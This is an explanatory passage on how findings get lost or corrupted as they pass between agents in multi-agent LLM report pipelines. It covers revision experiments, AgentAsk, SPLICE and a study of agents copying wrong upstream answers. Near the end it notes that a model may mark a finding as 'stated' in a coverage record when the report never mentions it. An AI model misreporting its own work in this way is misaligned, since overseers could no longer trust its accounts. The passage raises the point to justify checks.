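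One guided revision helped every model, but GPT-4.1 lost nearly half of that gain in the second revision. The system rewrote the whole report each time. In the second revision, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the web addresses it had cited and less than 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its web addresses and 27% of its five-word sequences, and it lost the fewest criteria.

Some of the lost material was information the reports needed. One guided revision raised the score of a report on detecting deepfakes from 50 to 79 points but dropped a statistic about harm to women. Another lowered the score of a report on the exchange operator CME Group from 14.0 to 10.1. It removed the mention of a $500 million debt due in 2028 and replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one.

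The agents also repeated their research in every round, so they may have lost some facts because a new search didn't find them. A reporting pipeline can avoid this by keeping the findings fixed and revising only the text. It also has an advantage over most research systems, which have no expert checklist to draw on. For omissions, the list of findings is the checklist. A revision could then work as follows:

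1. Check the draft for every finding on the list.
2. Give the writer the rows for the missing findings.
3. Tell it to change only the sentences that need to change.
4. Check every finding again, including those that were present before.
5. Keep the earlier draft if the new one has lost a flagged finding or contains fewer findings overall.

The writer should stop revising once the draft passes. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved in the second guided revision had averaged 44.7 points beforehand, while those that didn't had averaged 66.2. Part of this difference may be chance, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one. But a good draft also contains more good content that a rewrite can damage.

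Repeated revision uses many tokens if it includes new research. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read about 4 million tokens for its third report, 1.58 times as many as for its first. Changing a few sentences would use far fewer.

### Asking an upstream agent

A coverage check can't restore a finding that is missing from the list, but asking an upstream agent might. In Chu and Shen's lookup test, asking first solved a similar problem.

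AgentAsk, a system by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), puts a small model at each handoff. The model reads the message and, if it judges that something needs clarifying, sends a short question to one of the agents. Lin and colleagues studied 824 records of agent runs and classified 29.1% of the handoff errors as missing information.

In tests on mathematics, general knowledge and programming across four multi-agent frameworks, AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points when a small model, Qwen-3-4B, asked the questions, and by 4.4 to 4.7 points when GPT-5 asked them. The gain of up to 4.69% reported in the paper's abstract is the GPT-5 result. On one set of maths problems, the small model added 8% to the running time and about 5% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

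These gains may not carry over to reports. A missing condition in a maths problem is easy to notice because it often prevents the next agent from finishing, but a writer can finish a report without a missing warning. If the analyst reports only that losses reached 6.8%, a model at the handoff might request the earlier figure, but nothing in the message would prompt a question about duplicate accounts. A fixed question at every handoff, such as "Is there any reason to doubt these figures?", would be more likely to recover the warning.

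### Adding a missing link

*Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPLICE, a method for repairing a pipeline after it has run. SPLICE identifies answers that are likely to be poor and adds one link between two agents that weren't directly connected. The earlier agent writes a message meant to supply what the later agent lacks. The later agent and those after it then run again, and a trained model decides whether to keep the new answer or the original.

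In one case, the first agent obtained an identifier and an image from an online service, but the last agent received neither and reported that there were no results. After SPLICE added a link between the two agents, the final answer included the identifier and the image.

On ToolBench, which tests how well agents use online services, SPLICE raised the score from 0.6347 to 0.6856 at 1.44 times the original cost. Gong and colleagues also varied what the later agent received, while keeping the selection step:

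| What the later agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| Original run, no repair | 0.6347 |
| A second run with no new message | 0.6665 |
| Filler text of the same length | 0.6697 |
| The earlier agent's output, word for word | 0.6732 |
| The targeted message without its key fact | 0.6745 |
| The complete targeted message | 0.6856 |

About 60% of the gain came from doing a second run and choosing between the two answers, even with no new information. The rest came from the message, and most of its benefit over filler came from one fact. Forwarding the earlier agent's complete output did worse than a message written for the receiver. Opening all the missing links at once reduced the share of requests the system fully completed from 39.6% to 34.4%. Sending everything to the writer in response to lost findings could therefore make some reports worse.

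Two LLM judges examined 120 repairs that SPLICE had kept. In 71% to 74% of them, the earlier agent had a fact that the later one lacked, the message delivered it, and the revised output used it. The sample excludes repairs that SPLICE rejected, so agents probably use delivered facts less often across all repairs.

SPLICE could help if a wiring fault had kept the researcher's four findings from the writer, but it helps much less when the writer already has all six findings. Training it also requires tasks with reference answers, which business reports rarely have.

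### Fewer handoffs

Removing a handoff removes one place where findings can disappear. In June 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), which argued that developers should avoid splitting work among agents. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) compares the handoffs to a game of telephone. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Yan's post, one principle was that agents should share complete records of their work, not just individual messages.

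Anthropic published a much more favourable account the same month. According to a post on Arize's forum, its main result was that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, while single agents used about four times as many, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation. The result is also only for Anthropic's own models on its own test.

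The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because they involve different tasks. Agents can search for different facts independently, but when they edit the same program, one agent's change can break another's.

Cognition has since moderated its position. In *Multi-Agents*, a follow-up that ZenML dates to April 2026, Yan describes what the company has found to work, which it summarises as a narrower class of systems in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. ZenML notes that training models to communicate and delegate well is still difficult.

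*Anthropic Context Engineering* summarises Anthropic's later guide to managing context, which treats context as a limited resource. Anthropic recommends subagents that return only a summary, which conflicts with Yan's earlier advice to share complete records. The writer can miss a finding because a summary omits it or because a complete record surrounds it with too much other material. A list of findings with links to the complete records reduces both problems, because the writer can read the list first and open a record when it needs more detail.

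Having only one agent write the report doesn't prevent context neglect, as the subscription example shows. The models in Huang and colleagues' retention test did both the research and the writing, and still dropped or blurred much of what they had found. Merging the analyst and the writer would remove a handoff, but the merged agent would still need a coverage check.

### When an upstream finding is wrong

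The main objection to these remedies is that a writer agent pushed to use every finding will repeat upstream errors. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeat such errors despite having enough evidence to avoid them. A downstream agent answered questions from its own evidence, either with or without a message containing an upstream agent's answer. The study used five downstream models and five sets of tasks, including database queries and questions that require combining facts from several passages.

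The downstream models could answer 2,667 items correctly without the message, but they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong with it. The highest rate for any combination of model and task was 32%. In 77 (94%) of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues audited, the downstream model gave the same wrong answer as the message.

These rates understate the effect of a wrong message, because the message was right for many of the 2,667 items. On the database queries, the upstream answer was wrong for 92 items. GPT-4o-mini answered 17 of these correctly without the message but only 6 with it. The numbers are small, but this 65% drop is far above 11.1%.

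Several obvious defences didn't work reliably. Describing the message as unverified tool output or telling the model to prioritise its evidence made no measurable difference. Letting the model answer before it saw the message didn't protect it from a wrong message. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the reasoning that Gong and colleagues examined, the models nearly always cited the relevant evidence but followed the message anyway.

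Pointing out the exact location of the error helped most. A general warning helped less, and a warning about the wrong part didn't help at all.

Ignoring upstream messages isn't a good solution either, because removing a correct upstream answer lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points. To avoid lowering accuracy overall, a system that removes suspicious messages would need to be correct about 66% of the time on the database queries and about 94% of the time on a set of questions with fewer upstream errors.

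All of these tasks have one right answer, and Gong and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing. A report writer could be more vulnerable, since it often has no evidence apart from the findings. But it can also report a doubtful finding together with the reason for doubt, which the models in the study couldn't do.

### Account for every finding, accept none unchecked

For each finding's ID, the pipeline should record whether the report states the finding, states it with a caveat, corrects it or leaves it out. Any correction or omission needs a reason. The writer agent then doesn't have to present a wrong finding as fact, but it can't leave it out without explanation.

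The writer shouldn't be the only agent that checks the findings, because the models in the study had good evidence and still copied errors. A separate agent can use the source to answer a question, such as "What share of customers left this quarter?", without seeing the upstream answer. A program then compares the two answers. Gong and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they removed messages they knew were wrong and had a different model answer, scores on the affected items rose by 22 to 31 percentage points. In a real pipeline, no one would know in advance which messages were wrong, so the separate agent would have to check correct findings too.

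If the answers differ, the flag should name the figure and the suspected fault. F6 already does this by linking the 310 duplicate accounts to the 6.8% figure. A flag such as "data quality: moderate" is the kind of general warning that helped less in the study.

Checking each finding separately could add forty model calls for a report with forty findings. To make fewer calls, a developer can start with the flagged findings and the figures that the reader's decision depends on.

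The record of omissions matters most when space is short. The earlier seventeen-word alternative could include the note "Left out for length: the Basic plan's share of losses, Halden's price cut and the higher departure rate after long waits." The manager could ask for the missing findings, or object that the price cut should have come first. Most readers won't want a note listing forty findings, so the full record can stay in a log, with only the important omissions listed below the report.

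The record itself needs checking, because a model can write "F2: stated" about a report that never mentions the Basic plan. A program should look for each value in the text, and a person should approve any decision to omit a flagged finding.

With room for a short paragraph, the writer in the subscription example wouldn't need to leave anything out. This version keeps all six findings in fewer than 100 words:

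> Customer losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8% in a quarter, but the data count 310 accounts twice, so 6.8% may be too high. Of the customers who left, 62% were on the Basic plan. Support response time went from 5 to 19 hours, and customers who waited over 12 hours left at three times the rate of the rest. Halden cut its prices by 15% on 3 April. Before the company cuts its own prices or hires support staff, someone should remove the duplicates and check whether the losses began before Halden's cut.
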